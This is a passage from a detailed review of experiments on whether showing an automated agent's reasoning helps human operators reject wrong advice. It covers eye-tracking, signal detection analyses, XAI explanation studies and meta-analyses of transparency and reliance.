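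Less checking combined with worse detection looks more like over-trust than efficiency. But the operators were not accepting or rejecting recommendations, and the transparency displays were added to the usual ones, so they may have missed deviations because they were looking at the agent instead of the plant. That would also be a drawback of transparency, but it would come from divided attention, not from the agent seeming more credible.

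The review covers two studies that used eye-tracking to compare levels of transparency. In one, participants looked at the displays for longer at a time when the agent was more transparent, and in the other, nothing changed. Neither result suggests that people ignore the added information. However, operators catch errors by comparing the graph with the map, and someone can look at a graph for a long time without doing that. It would be useful to record whether operators looked from the disputed figure to its source before deciding.

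### Explanations from machine-learning systems

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable, have met the same problem. Many justified their work with studies in which people made better decisions when the system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that those studies found gains only when the system alone was more accurate than both the human and the human-machine team.

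When a system is more accurate than the people using it, they can improve just by deferring to it. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and people working alone are right 70 per cent, any feature that gets people to copy the system more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them understand anything.

Bansal and colleagues paired people with a system about as accurate as they were and tested the pairs on three datasets. The pairs did better than either partner alone, a result they call complementary performance. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, but it made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

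Bansal and colleagues found the pattern that the credibility argument predicts. Their study is a stronger test than most of the vehicle experiments because they tried to remove the advantage of simply agreeing with a better decision-maker. The finding may not hold for kinds of explanation they didn't test, and they ended by asking whether designers could develop explanations that encourage appropriate trust.

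Language models make the question more pressing because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, to find which features of the responses affected reliance. They then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants to isolate three of those features: explanations (details offered in support of an answer), inconsistencies within the explanations, and links to sources.

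Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Reliance on incorrect answers was lower when the response included sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies. They conclude that providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies and other signs of unreliability are promising ways to encourage appropriate reliance, but that designers should always test such features with users before deployment.

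The explanations in this experiment gave supporting details rather than a record of how the model reached its answer, unlike the Recommender's bar graph, which shows the calculation behind the advice. The effect of inconsistencies suggests that an explanation can lead readers to doubt a wrong answer by contradicting itself, since a reader who sees two statements that can't both be true has reason for doubt without knowing the right answer. When a wrong explanation is consistent with itself, as the Recommender's graph and table are in the storm example, the reader has to find a contradiction somewhere else.

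A source lets readers check the advice. A source that nobody opens might still make the agent seem more competent, which may be why Kim and colleagues specify that sources should be accurate and relevant. They also examined how often people clicked on the sources and how the effect of sources depended on whether there was an explanation.

### The reply from the other vehicle experiments

In most of the Western Australian experiments, greater transparency did not reduce how often participants caught errors. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found that participants rejected 72 per cent of wrong recommendations with the low-transparency display and 73 per cent with the high-transparency one, a difference far from significant. They accepted about 86 per cent of right recommendations with the low-transparency display and 91 per cent with the high-transparency one, so they accepted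 more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. Transparency had no significant effect on correct rejections in either experiment in Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 paper, although in the first the rate was highest with low transparency and lowest with high transparency.

Explanations did not add to the complementary performance that Bansal and colleagues observed, but the detailed display may have done so in the 2024 experiment. Without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time, and the Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions. Weighting the rates above by the share of right and wrong advice gives an overall accuracy of about 82 or 83 per cent with low transparency and 86 or 87 per cent with high transparency, so with the detailed display the pair did better than either alone. The margin over unaided work is small, and some of it may come from practice,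 since the students completed the unaided missions first.

However, the credibility effect could still be present even if the rate of correct rejection doesn't change. The display may have made errors easier to find and also made participants more inclined to agree, with the two effects cancelling out. The 2024 figures fit this explanation. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, and response bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, further towards agreement, as it has on average across the group's vehicle experiments. If sensitivity had risen and bias had stayed at −0.25, the formulas for d′ and c imply that participants would have rejected about 80 per cent of wrong advice. The greater readiness to agree seems to have offset most of that gain.

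Nor is the extra readiness necessarily a mistake. When advice is right 75 per cent of the time and both kinds of error are equally bad, the bias that produces the most correct choices is

c = ln(0.25 ÷ 0.75) ÷ d′

which comes to about −0.5 for a d′ of 2.15. Participants with the high-transparency display averaged −0.39, so they were still agreeing slightly less than would have maximised their score.

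The best bias, c, changes if one error is worse than the other. If accepting a bad plan does three times as much harm as refusing a good one, the best value of c is zero, and the stronger leaning towards agreement is in the wrong direction. Even then, the 2024 participants did better with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one, because they accepted more right plans without accepting more wrong ones.

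This defence leaves out the most unfavourable result. The 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's vehicle experiments and found no average change in correct rejections. The pool can't include the experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which sensitivity fell with high transparency, because all four of the earlier experiments in the pool showed higher sensitivity. There may be a good reason for leaving it out, since the versions of the task differ. For example, the later one replaced search time with discoverability as a measure of each vehicle. But if the differences between versions explain why operators caught fewer errors in 2021, the pooled result applies only to displays like the later ones, and designers of other displays can't rely on it.

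## The case that it helps only operators who check, when checking can reveal the error

With greater transparency, operators rejected more errors in one vehicle experiment, fewer in another and about the same number in most of the rest. People who hold the third position attribute the difference to how operators use the display. A wrong figure on a graph leads an operator to reject a bad plan only if the operator compares it with the right figure. A display can therefore help only operators who make that comparison, and only if the comparison can reveal the error. Transparency may help operators catch more errors by making checking easier, or it may lead them to catch fewer by persuading them that they needn't check.

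### When people look

The position draws on research into supervisory monitoring, the work of watching over a system that mostly runs itself. John Senders had five people watch six dials whose pointers moved at different rates. *Visual sampling processes revisited*, by Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, reports that the number of glances at a dial rose linearly with its bandwidth, a measure of how fast the pointer's reading changes. The paper also repeats the experiment with modern eye-tracking equipment, and a review by Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, concludes that the original findings hold up. It makes sense to watch a fast dial more often because each reading goes out of date sooner.

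Later theorists, among them Neville Moray and Christopher Wickens, added what the information is worth and what it costs to get. Wickens's SEEV model is named after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give it as

P(looking at an area) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

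The capital letters describe the display and the lowercase letters are weights. Salience is how strongly something, such as a flashing warning, attracts attention. Effort is the work of looking, such as turning the head towards an overhead panel, and it is the only term that makes looking less likely. Expectancy is how often something new appears in that place. Value is how important the information is, or how serious it would be to miss it. In an example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has a weight of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has a weight of 0.2. The front window matters a lot to the first task and a little to the second, so its value is 0.5, compared with 0.08 for the main flight display.

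Wickens, Sebok and colleagues compared the model's predictions of where pilots' attention would go with their scanning of a realistic 747 cockpit, and found a correlation of 0.85. This is good evidence that the model predicts where trained people look, but an operator checking a plan has to look at two figures, notice that they differ and work out whether the difference matters. The third position extends a theory of where people look to a task that also involves reasoning, and the cockpit data do not show that this extension works.

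### A rule for when a check is worth making

The earlier sum for Loft and colleagues' calculator assumed that the calculator would expose any error. Checks made by eye are less dependable, since an operator can easily overlook a storm that is missing from a graph. A simple rule that allows for this, meant only as an illustration, is

check when p × q × L > k

As before, p is the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and L is the loss from a wrong plan. The new term q is the chance that a check would expose the error, and k is now the time and effort of checking instead of a fee. Suppose L is 100, q is 0.7 and k is 10. If the Recommender is right 65 per cent of the time and the operator knows it, the left side is 0.35 × 0.7 × 100, or 24.5, so the operator checks. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, the left side is 7 and the operator doesn't. Gegoff and colleagues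 compared these two reliabilities in 2023. The two sides are equal when p is about 0.14, so with these values operators stop checking once the Recommender is right more than about 86 per cent of the time.

Skipping the checks doesn't leave the operator worse off on average. Over 100 missions with the better Recommender, checking every plan would stop seven of the ten wrong ones and save 700, but the checks would cost 1,000. A wrong plan may cost the organisation more than it costs the operator, however. If it costs the commander 1,000 and the operator only 100, the commander would want every plan checked, but the operator would still skip the checks.

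Transparency can change three of the four quantities, as the next table shows.

| Recommender and display | Believed p | q | k | p × q × L | Does the operator check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 65%, plain display | 0.35 | 0.7 | 10 | 24.5 | Yes |
| Right 90%, plain display | 0.10 | 0.7 | 10 | 7 | No |
| Right 90%, display that eases checking | 0.10 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Right 90%, display that eases checking and also reassures | 0.05 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | No |

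In the third row, the operator now catches nine wrong plans in ten. In the fourth, the display makes checking just as easy, but the operator now believes errors are half as common as they really are. All ten wrong plans therefore go through, as they did with the plain display.

Under this rule, a display does harm only if it stops checks that operators would otherwise have made. If a Recommender is right 80 per cent of the time, the left side is 14 with the plain display, and the operator checks. A display that halves the believed p but leaves q and k alone lowers the left side to 7, and the operator stops checking. If the display also raised q to 0.9 and lowered k to 5, the operator would keep checking until the believed p fell below about 0.06. So under the rule, operators can keep checking despite a fair amount of misplaced confidence if the display makes errors easier to find, but not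 if it is merely neat.

### Making the check cheaper

Researchers in explainable AI have proposed a similar account. Several studies had found that people accepted just as much wrong advice when they were shown explanations, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of thought. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people were choosing whether to use the explanations. In the earlier studies, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to use it.

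They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants in all, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people scored alone in pilot tests. In the main explanation condition, a highlighted line showed the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it to the end could find the mistake. They measured the share of wrong recommendations that participants accepted.

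Without an explanation, participants accepted more wrong exits on medium mazes than on easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits than those who didn't. Tracing a route through a maze that size is faster than solving it by eye.

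The second study used the same mazes but changed the explanation. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to map onto the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong exits than participants with the highlighted line, and about as many as participants with no explanation. This result counts against the credibility argument, which predicts that a long, careful-looking list of steps will make people more trusting. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues had removed as many influences on trust as they could. They gave no figure for the AI's accuracy and no feedback during the test, and they always called its answers "suggestions". The studies are therefore a good test of the effect of changing k, but a weaker test of whether explanations lower the believed p.

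In a third, exploratory study, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and no participant accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, and each got about three wrong recommendations. Designers could not easily copy the color change, because software that could detect where its route broke the rules would not have recommended that route. Still, the result suggests that people seldom follow advice they can see is wrong, and that misuse therefore comes mainly from errors they have not seen.

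In one of the other two studies, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the other, participants gave up more pay to have explanations on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for explanations that highlighted the route than for written ones. Both results are consistent with people weighing effort against benefit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. The mazes were a low-stakes game, which some participants enjoyed for its own sake, and every explanation accurately described the simulated AI's route. The researchers expect worse explanations to weaken the effect.

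Difficulty may also affect checking differently outside the maze task. The maze AI was wrong equally often at every size, so a harder maze only made checking take more effort. In the second ship-collision experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the aid was less reliable on harder problems, and participants followed it less on those. A hard case can discourage checking by raising k or encourage it by raising p, depending on whether the software is also less reliable on it.

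### Explanations that leave nothing to check

Fok and Weld (2023) took the argument further in *In Search of Verifiability*, claiming that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They judge improvement by the complementary performance that Bansal and colleagues measured.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier tests of explanations by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five where it did, including the maze work, the human-AI pairs achieved complementary performance. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did, but they performed equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is strikingly clean, but whether an explanation allows verification is a matter of judgement, and the studies' results had already been published when Fok and Weld classified them. Someone who sorted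 the studies without knowing the results might have classified some of them differently.

Most of the explanations that failed listed the features that had influenced the AI, such as the words in a film review that made it judge the review positive. A reader can see that those words are positive and still not know whether the review as a whole is. But if the AI answers a factual question and highlights a sentence from a trusted source, the reader can use that sentence to tell whether the answer is right. Kim and colleagues' later finding, that accurate sources reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers, fits this distinction.

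If the AI claims that the maze has a route and draws one, checking the drawing can confirm the claim but can't refute it, because a real route may still exist even if the drawn one goes through a wall. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three routes will help but drawing only one will not, since it doesn't show that the other two are longer. Choosing between two vehicles is also a comparison, and the high-transparency graph in the Western Australian task has bars for both. The graph therefore meets the condition that checking can reveal the error, provided the operator also checks the bars against the map.

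Finding a flaw in the explanation can also mislead operators. Fok and Weld point out that the AI may be right for the wrong reason, so a person who spots the bad reason may reject a good answer. Tatasciore and colleagues put harmless errors into some missions partly to discourage this habit. The illustrative rule leaves out this risk because it counts the errors that checking exposes but not the sound plans that a careless check might reject.

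Fok and Weld also disagree with the Army laboratory about whether an explanation must give the agent's actual reasons. Chen's case for transparency depends on the display doing so, but Fok and Weld argue that it matters little for a single decision. The full list of weights in a large statistical model is accurate but useless for checking its answer. A justification invented afterwards could misdescribe how the software reached its answer and still let the operator confirm the plan. True reasons may still help over a longer period, by teaching the operator where the software tends to fail.

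Some advice is impossible to check at the time. Fok and Weld's example is predicting whether an offender will reoffend, which depends partly on chance and on facts unavailable to both the person and the software. The same is true of a forecast that fog will clear before a vehicle arrives. In these cases the rule's q is close to zero, and showing the reasoning cannot make up for that.

### Letting operators ask for the reasoning

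If people look at information when they think it is worth the effort, those who ask for it should use it better than those who get it automatically. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with adaptable transparency, in which the operator chooses a low- or high-transparency display on each mission. They expected students who chose high transparency to process the display more thoroughly and so accept and reject advice more accurately.

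In the first experiment, the 73 students rated each mission's difficulty after the six-second preview. The experimenters then set the display on 100 missions, and the student chose it on the other 50. The second experiment, with 88 students, had no preview, no difficulty ratings and no labels marking missions as high or low risk. The low display appeared by default, and the student could click for more at any time during the mission.

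| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missions on which students chose the high display | 39% | 43% |
| Students who never chose it | 16% | 24% |
| Students who chose it every time | 5% | 14% |

These rates are low, given that the high display took only a click and appeared at once. The students who did vary their choice did so sensibly. In the first experiment, they had rated the missions on which they asked for the high display 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, against 3.9 for the others. In the second, 63 per cent of those who asked at least once said difficulty had guided them.

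The rule explains this if the display mainly saves effort. At 80 per cent reliability, with q and L as before, a check is worth 14 points. Suppose that checking a hard mission takes 16 points of effort with the low display and 8 with the high one. The student would check only with the high display, for a gain of 6 points. On an easy mission, checking might take 5 points of effort with the low display and 4 with the high one. The student would then check either way, and the high display would save only 1 point, which the effort of asking for it could easily outweigh.

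The rule also predicts that students will ask more often when a mistake costs more, but they did not. Vasconcelos and colleagues did find an effect of money, even though their participants had no calculator to buy. That counts against the idea that stakes matter only when an extra check is available. The size of the stakes may explain the difference. The larger maze bonus was 50 times the smaller one and applied to half the session, whereas the students knew only that wrong choices on high-risk missions would cut their bonus more, and the risk label varied between missions.

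Asking for the reasoning did not help the students catch errors either. In both experiments, their correct rejection rates and sensitivity did not differ significantly from those with either fixed display. They accepted more correct advice than they did with the fixed low display, about 91 per cent against 88 in the first experiment, where the rate with the fixed high display was also about 91 per cent. In that experiment they rated their workload higher when they had to choose, although they did half as many missions.

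In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) also let people ask for information. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, those participants asked on 68 per cent of trials. They decided faster and reported more trust than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, but their accuracy was similar. Letting people ask for information did not make their decisions more accurate in either study.

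Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that students may have misjudged which missions they needed help with. They do not claim that students asked too rarely, and they could not compare missions where students asked for help with missions where they didn't, because the ones where they asked were harder to begin with. Students may also have used the display as a quick summary of the two vehicles without comparing it with the map, which would explain why they accepted more correct advice but caught no more errors.

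### Could any result count against it?

This last explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and the third position makes such explanations easy to find. Most experiments record the operator's choice and how long it took, but not the believed p, the effort checking required or whether the operator checked. A supporter can therefore explain a rise in correct rejections by saying that the display made checking easier, and a fall by saying that it reassured people. If correct rejections stay level, as they do on average in the Western Australian group's pooled analysis, a supporter can say that the two effects cancelled out.

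Other kinds of null result are just as easy to fit to this account. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, an experiment with a fast-changing situation, transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. Supporters of the account can answer that checking took too much time or effort in that task, and they may be right. But if the only evidence for this is that people failed to benefit, the account doesn't explain the result.

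A 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this case. When they withheld the recommendation on half of the missions, participants seemed to scrutinise the extra information more on those missions. Yet the information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. If transparency worked through scrutiny, the benefit should have been larger where people scrutinised more, as Gegoff and colleagues had predicted. One reply is that a recommendation gives the operator a definite claim to check, which is easier than solving the mission afresh, but that explanation would need its own test.

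To test the position properly, experimenters have to observe the checking itself. Tatasciore and colleagues call for eye tracking or for information unmasking, in which figures stay hidden until the participant uncovers them. The vehicle task suits eye tracking because the graph, the map and the alerts occupy separate windows. In the storm example, a check would appear as an eye movement between the "+10" on the graph and the "+14" on the map, in either direction. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such methods, describes gaze frequency and duration as the main measures and reports inconsistent results from patterns of eye movement. Experimenters would therefore need to define in advance which movement counts as a check.

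Factors unrelated to p or L may also lead operators to look. *Expectancy or Salience?* (2023), another replication of Senders's dial experiment, found that both conspicuousness and rate of change drive attention. A bright border around the winning bar could draw operators' eyes to the graph and keep them there.

Unmasking gives a cleaner record, since each click shows which figure the participant wanted to see. It makes checking take more effort, so people will probably check less than they would on an ordinary screen, but experimenters can use this by deliberately varying the effort, for instance by delaying the map's storm value by one second on some missions and by four on others. The position could then be tested. It predicts that checks will become rarer as the delay grows, and that a high-transparency display will raise correct rejections only on missions where the operator uncovered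 the true value. If the display raised them just as much where nobody had looked, operators would be catching errors in some other way.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because operators choose when to check, and those who check more may be more able or more suspicious. Experimenters could avoid this problem by automatically revealing the true value on randomly chosen missions and seeing whether the operator then rejects the plan.

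## Do operators reject more wrong advice, or only accept more right advice?

In most experiments that measured responses to both right and wrong plans from the software, operators with a fuller display accepted more of the right ones. The three positions differ on whether those operators also rejected more of the wrong ones.

### Counting the decisions in the 2024 experiment

The 2024 vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues is well suited to this question because each student received 25 wrong recommendations at each level of transparency, 2.5 times as many as in the group's 2025 experiments. The table covers only the 64 students who saw no confidence labels, which isolates the effect of the display. It converts their average rates into decisions per 100 missions, 75 with right advice and 25 with wrong advice.

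| | Low transparency | High transparency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted, of 75 | 63.75 (85%) | 68.25 (91%) | +4.5 |
| Wrong plans rejected, of 25 | 18 (72%) | 18.25 (73%) | +0.25 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 81.75 | 86.5 | +4.75 |

About 95 per cent of the improvement came from accepting right plans. At the measured rate, a student would catch one more wrong plan in about every 400 missions with the better display. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the unrounded gain could be anywhere from nothing to half a wrong plan per 100 missions. The rise in accepted right plans was highly significant, with a standardised effect of 0.70, where 0.8 counts as large. The change in rejected wrong plans could easily be due to chance.

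The students' mistakes changed in the same way. With the low-transparency display, they refused about 11 right plans and accepted 7 wrong ones per 100 missions. With the high-transparency display, both figures were just under 7, so they refused 40 per cent fewer right plans but accepted almost as many wrong ones.

Before the experiment, the 64 students completed 20 practice missions without the Recommender and chose the right vehicle on 84 per cent of them. The fuller display made right advice more useful, but when the advice was wrong, the students still scored 73 per cent, about 11 points below their practice score.

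That 11-point gap probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. The Recommender gives wrong advice only when the hazard it mishandles is big enough to change the answer, so the two vehicles are often closely matched on those missions. Students might have scored below 84 per cent on them even without advice. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two displays, because the missions in each were similarly difficult.

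The students also made correct decisions faster with the high-transparency display, averaging 10.7 seconds instead of 11.9. But nearly four in five of their correct decisions were acceptances, so the difference is weak evidence that the display helped them find mistakes faster.

### Where the improvement went

Signal detection theory gives one explanation of why the students improved without catching more errors. With high transparency, they were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they were also readier to agree, which offset most of the gain in catching errors (see the section on credibility). For the 64 students without confidence labels, the rates in the table give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.62 with low transparency and 1.95 with high. The criterion (c), which is lower when people are readier to agree, was −0.23 with low transparency and −0.36 with high.

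Suppose their d′ had risen to 1.95 but their bias had stayed at −0.23. Then

z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −0.98 + 0.23 = −0.75

so they would have accepted about 23 per cent of wrong plans and rejected 77 per cent. They would also have accepted about 89 per cent of right plans. Over 100 missions, they would have caught about one more wrong plan than they really did and accepted about two fewer right ones.

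These values of d′ and c come from the group's average rates. Tatasciore and colleagues instead calculated them for each student and then averaged, which gives a d′ rising from 1.79 to 2.18 and a c moving from −0.23 to −0.40. The two methods give different results because z is not linear. If one operator accepts 98 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice, and another accepts 50 per cent of right advice and 2 per cent of wrong, each has a d′ of about 2.05, but their average rates of 74 and 26 per cent give a d′ of only 1.29. When operators differ in how readily they accept advice, averaging the rates first understates how well they tell right advice from wrong. With the averages of the individual values, the same calculation puts the correct rejection rate at about 80 per cent instead of 77.

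However, signal detection theory assumes that the operator forms a single impression of how sound a plan looks and accepts the plan if that impression is above some threshold. A display might instead help people confirm right plans without helping them find fault with wrong ones. This is plausible in the vehicle task. On most missions with right advice, everything on the graph agrees with the map, which may reassure a student who was unsure of their own arithmetic. On missions with wrong advice, the student still has to find the one figure that doesn't match.

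The 2024 rates fit both explanations equally well under a simpler model. In this model, on some missions the student works out for certain whether the plan is right. On the rest, the student guesses, accepting the plan some of the time. The values in the first three rows below are invented to fit the rates, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

| | Low transparency | High transparency, if students became more discerning and readier to agree | High transparency, if it only helped them confirm right plans |
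|---|---|---|---|
| Establishes that a right plan is right | 57% | 64% | 74% |
| Establishes that a wrong plan is wrong | 57% | 64% | 58% |
| Accepts when unsure | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Right plans accepted | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Wrong plans rejected | 72% | 73% | 73% |

If seeing the agent's reasoning made the students both more discerning and readier to agree, their readiness to agree hid a gain in error catching. Signal detection theory predicts that keeping them as cautious as before, perhaps with a warning or a heavier penalty for accepting a bad plan, would raise the share of wrong plans they rejected to about 77 per cent. If the reasoning only helped them confirm right plans, there is no hidden gain, and a warning would add no more rejections of wrong plans than it would with the plain display.

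The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Experimenters could find out by varying the penalty for accepting a wrong plan and measuring both rates at each penalty. If the first explanation is right, students with the high-transparency display should catch clearly more wrong plans than students with the low-transparency display whenever both groups are equally ready to agree. If the second is right, they should catch about the same number of wrong plans but accept more right ones.

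### Six experiments pooled

A single experiment could have come out this way by chance. To check, Tatasciore and colleagues combined the difference between high and low transparency across the six vehicle experiments in which their group had varied it, two of them new in the 2025 paper. In an analysis of this kind, each experiment's difference gets a weight, and the pooled difference is

Σ(weight × difference) ÷ Σ(weight)

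Experiments that measured their difference more precisely get more weight. The researchers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect may vary between experiments. This is the more cautious choice because it usually gives a wider margin of error.

Across the six experiments, high transparency led students to accept significantly more right advice, but how often they rejected wrong advice did not reliably change. Their sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell right advice from wrong, was significantly higher, and Tatasciore and colleagues attribute this gain to the increase in accepted right advice. High transparency also made students more inclined to agree with the agent, sped up their correct decisions, lowered their workload and raised their trust.

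The two new experiments fit the pattern, though less clearly than the earlier ones. In the first, students accepted more right advice with the high display, and c moved from −0.30 to −0.48, while d′ did not change significantly. In the second, the overall test for d′ across the low, high and self-chosen displays was not quite significant (p = .07), so the researchers did not compare high with low. In the pooled analysis, however, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between high and low did not include zero. The overall test could have missed a difference between these two displays because it also included the self-chosen one.

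Students may need time to learn to use the graph. In the second experiment, the displays made no difference to d′ or to acceptance of right advice among students using them in the first block of 50 missions. Among those using them in the third block, the high-transparency display improved both, with standardised effects of about 0.6. The effect on correct rejections did not differ significantly with practice, so students seem to have learned mainly how to recognise a good plan.

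The pooled analysis is good evidence that the pattern is real in this task, and the researchers included their own disappointing results. But all six experiments came from one group and used much the same task, with mostly student participants. They can't include the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which correct rejections fell (see the section on credibility).

### Ship identification

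An experiment with a different task and different people had an even more lopsided result. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017), a master's thesis at the University of Adelaide, tested 27 civilian staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, who had little or no experience of the task. They had to decide whether ships on a simulated radar display were friendly, neutral or suspect. An agent recommended an identity for each ship using data from an uncrewed aircraft's camera, radar and electronic sensors.

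The agent was wrong about 6 of the 20 ships at each level of transparency, because it lacked information from the operator's own radar and from the signals that ships broadcast to identify themselves. Its reasons were accurate but incomplete, as in the multi-vehicle experiment by Mercado and colleagues, where greater transparency led participants to reject more wrong plans.

The low-transparency display used coloured markers to show whether the agent considered a ship's appearance, movement or electronic signals a possible threat. The medium display added text explaining each assessment, and the high display added text about what to expect next. The counts below are calculated from the thesis's percentages. A rejection counted as correct only if the participant refused the wrong identity and chose the right one.

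| Transparency | Right advice accepted, of 378 | Wrong advice correctly rejected, of 162 | d′ | c | Time to reject wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 317 (84%) | 134 (83%) | 1.99 | −0.01 | 25.6 s |
| Medium | 354 (94%) | 123 (76%) | 2.23 | −0.33 | 33.1 s |
| High | 369 (98%) | 132 (81%) | 2.66 | −0.34 | 33.0 s |

The group made 50 more correct decisions out of 540 with the high display than with the low one, raising overall accuracy from about 84 to 93 per cent. They accepted 52 more right identifications but rejected two fewer wrong ones.

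The shift in c came entirely from adding the agent's reasons, which made participants more willing to agree but did not significantly raise d′. With reasons shown, they accepted 35 wrong identifications, compared with 23 on the low display. Adding projections then raised d′ without changing the bias, and wrong acceptances fell to 25. But the correct rejection rates did not differ significantly between the three displays, so the apparent harm from reasons alone and the apparent recovery with projections could both be noise.

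Chan's participants took about seven seconds longer to reject wrong advice when they could see the agent's reasons, but did not take significantly longer to accept right advice. If they had needed the extra time only to read more text, they should have taken longer to accept right advice too. Chan suggests that people may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule an agent that has given its reasons, and cites research showing that people give more weight to evidence for what they already believe than to evidence against it. This differs a little from the idea that a neat display stops people checking, since participants seem to have spent longer on the wrong advice they rejected, and still rejected no more of it. However, these times cover only the errors that participants caught, and those who accepted wrong advice may have hardly looked at it.

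The result probably differs from that of Mercado and colleagues for two reasons. Chan's participants already caught 83 per cent of errors with the low display, so they had less room to improve. Nearly all had tertiary qualifications, and they could consult a booklet with a decision tree and a list of suspicious behaviours. Chan's displays also left out the agent's uncertainty, which had accounted for part of the earlier gain and which Chan proposed testing separately. But participants in the earlier experiment also rejected more wrong plans when the display added only the reasoning, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

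### Drones and the wider literature

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) concludes that explanations made automation bias worse. Online participants answered questions about missions in which small drones made decisions and explained them. When the drone's decision was wrong, participants answered 23 per cent of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent when it was right. Five domain experts accepted a wrong decision and believed there was a person in the scene when there wasn't.

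The experts' mistake matters because most of this evidence comes from novices. The percentages compare right decisions with wrong ones. They show that a mistaken drone misled people, but measuring how much the explanation contributed would require knowing how people did on the same missions without the explanation.

Reviews that combine many experiments give a more favourable picture. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), a master's thesis at Colorado State University, reports that a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency reduced errors both in routine use and when the automation failed. The standardised effect was −1.02 in routine use but only −0.44 in failures, when people most needed the help.

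This is the best available evidence that the benefit is not confined to accepting right advice. However, Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency increased people's dependence on automation much more in failures (0.92) than in routine use (0.22). That is hard to reconcile with fewer errors, unless different studies contributed to the dependence and error results or dependence did not always mean following the automation's mistakes. Recovering from a failure can also mean taking over from a machine that has stopped working, which is a different skill from spotting a plausible wrong plan.

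Another meta-analysis, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies but could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The choice of studies could explain why the two meta-analyses differ. Short also lists five studies in which greater transparency neither improved accuracy nor significantly reduced it. These accuracy results don't show whether operators rejected more wrong advice.

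### How little a few wrong plans can show

Most of these experiments would often have missed a real change in correct rejections, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the display made no difference. In both of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, each student received wrong advice on only ten of the 50 missions with each display, so a single decision moves a student's correct rejection rate by ten percentage points.

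The table gives the same figure for three designs, along with a rough estimate of the range in which the group's average change would fall 95 per cent of the time by chance alone. The estimate assumes that everyone catches about three-quarters of wrong plans.

| | Wrong plans per person with each display | Effect of one decision on a person's rate | Chance variation in the group's average change |
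|---|---|---|---|
| Chan, 27 participants | 6 | 17 points | about ±9 points |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, 73 and 88 participants | 10 | 10 points | about ±4 points |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024, 131 participants | 25 | 4 points | about ±2 points |

The real margins are wider because people also differ in how much a display helps or misleads them. Chan acknowledged that having so few wrong recommendations made the rates highly variable and may explain the lack of significant results.

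For the 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 students would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a standardised effect (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) of 0.43, the size they expected from their earlier work. With ten wrong plans per display, chance alone spreads the individual changes in correct rejection rate by about 19 points, so an effect of 0.43 means an improvement of at least 8 points. The experiments would have had at best a 60 per cent chance of finding a significant effect if the true improvement were 5 points, about what the 2024 students would have achieved if they had not become readier to agree.

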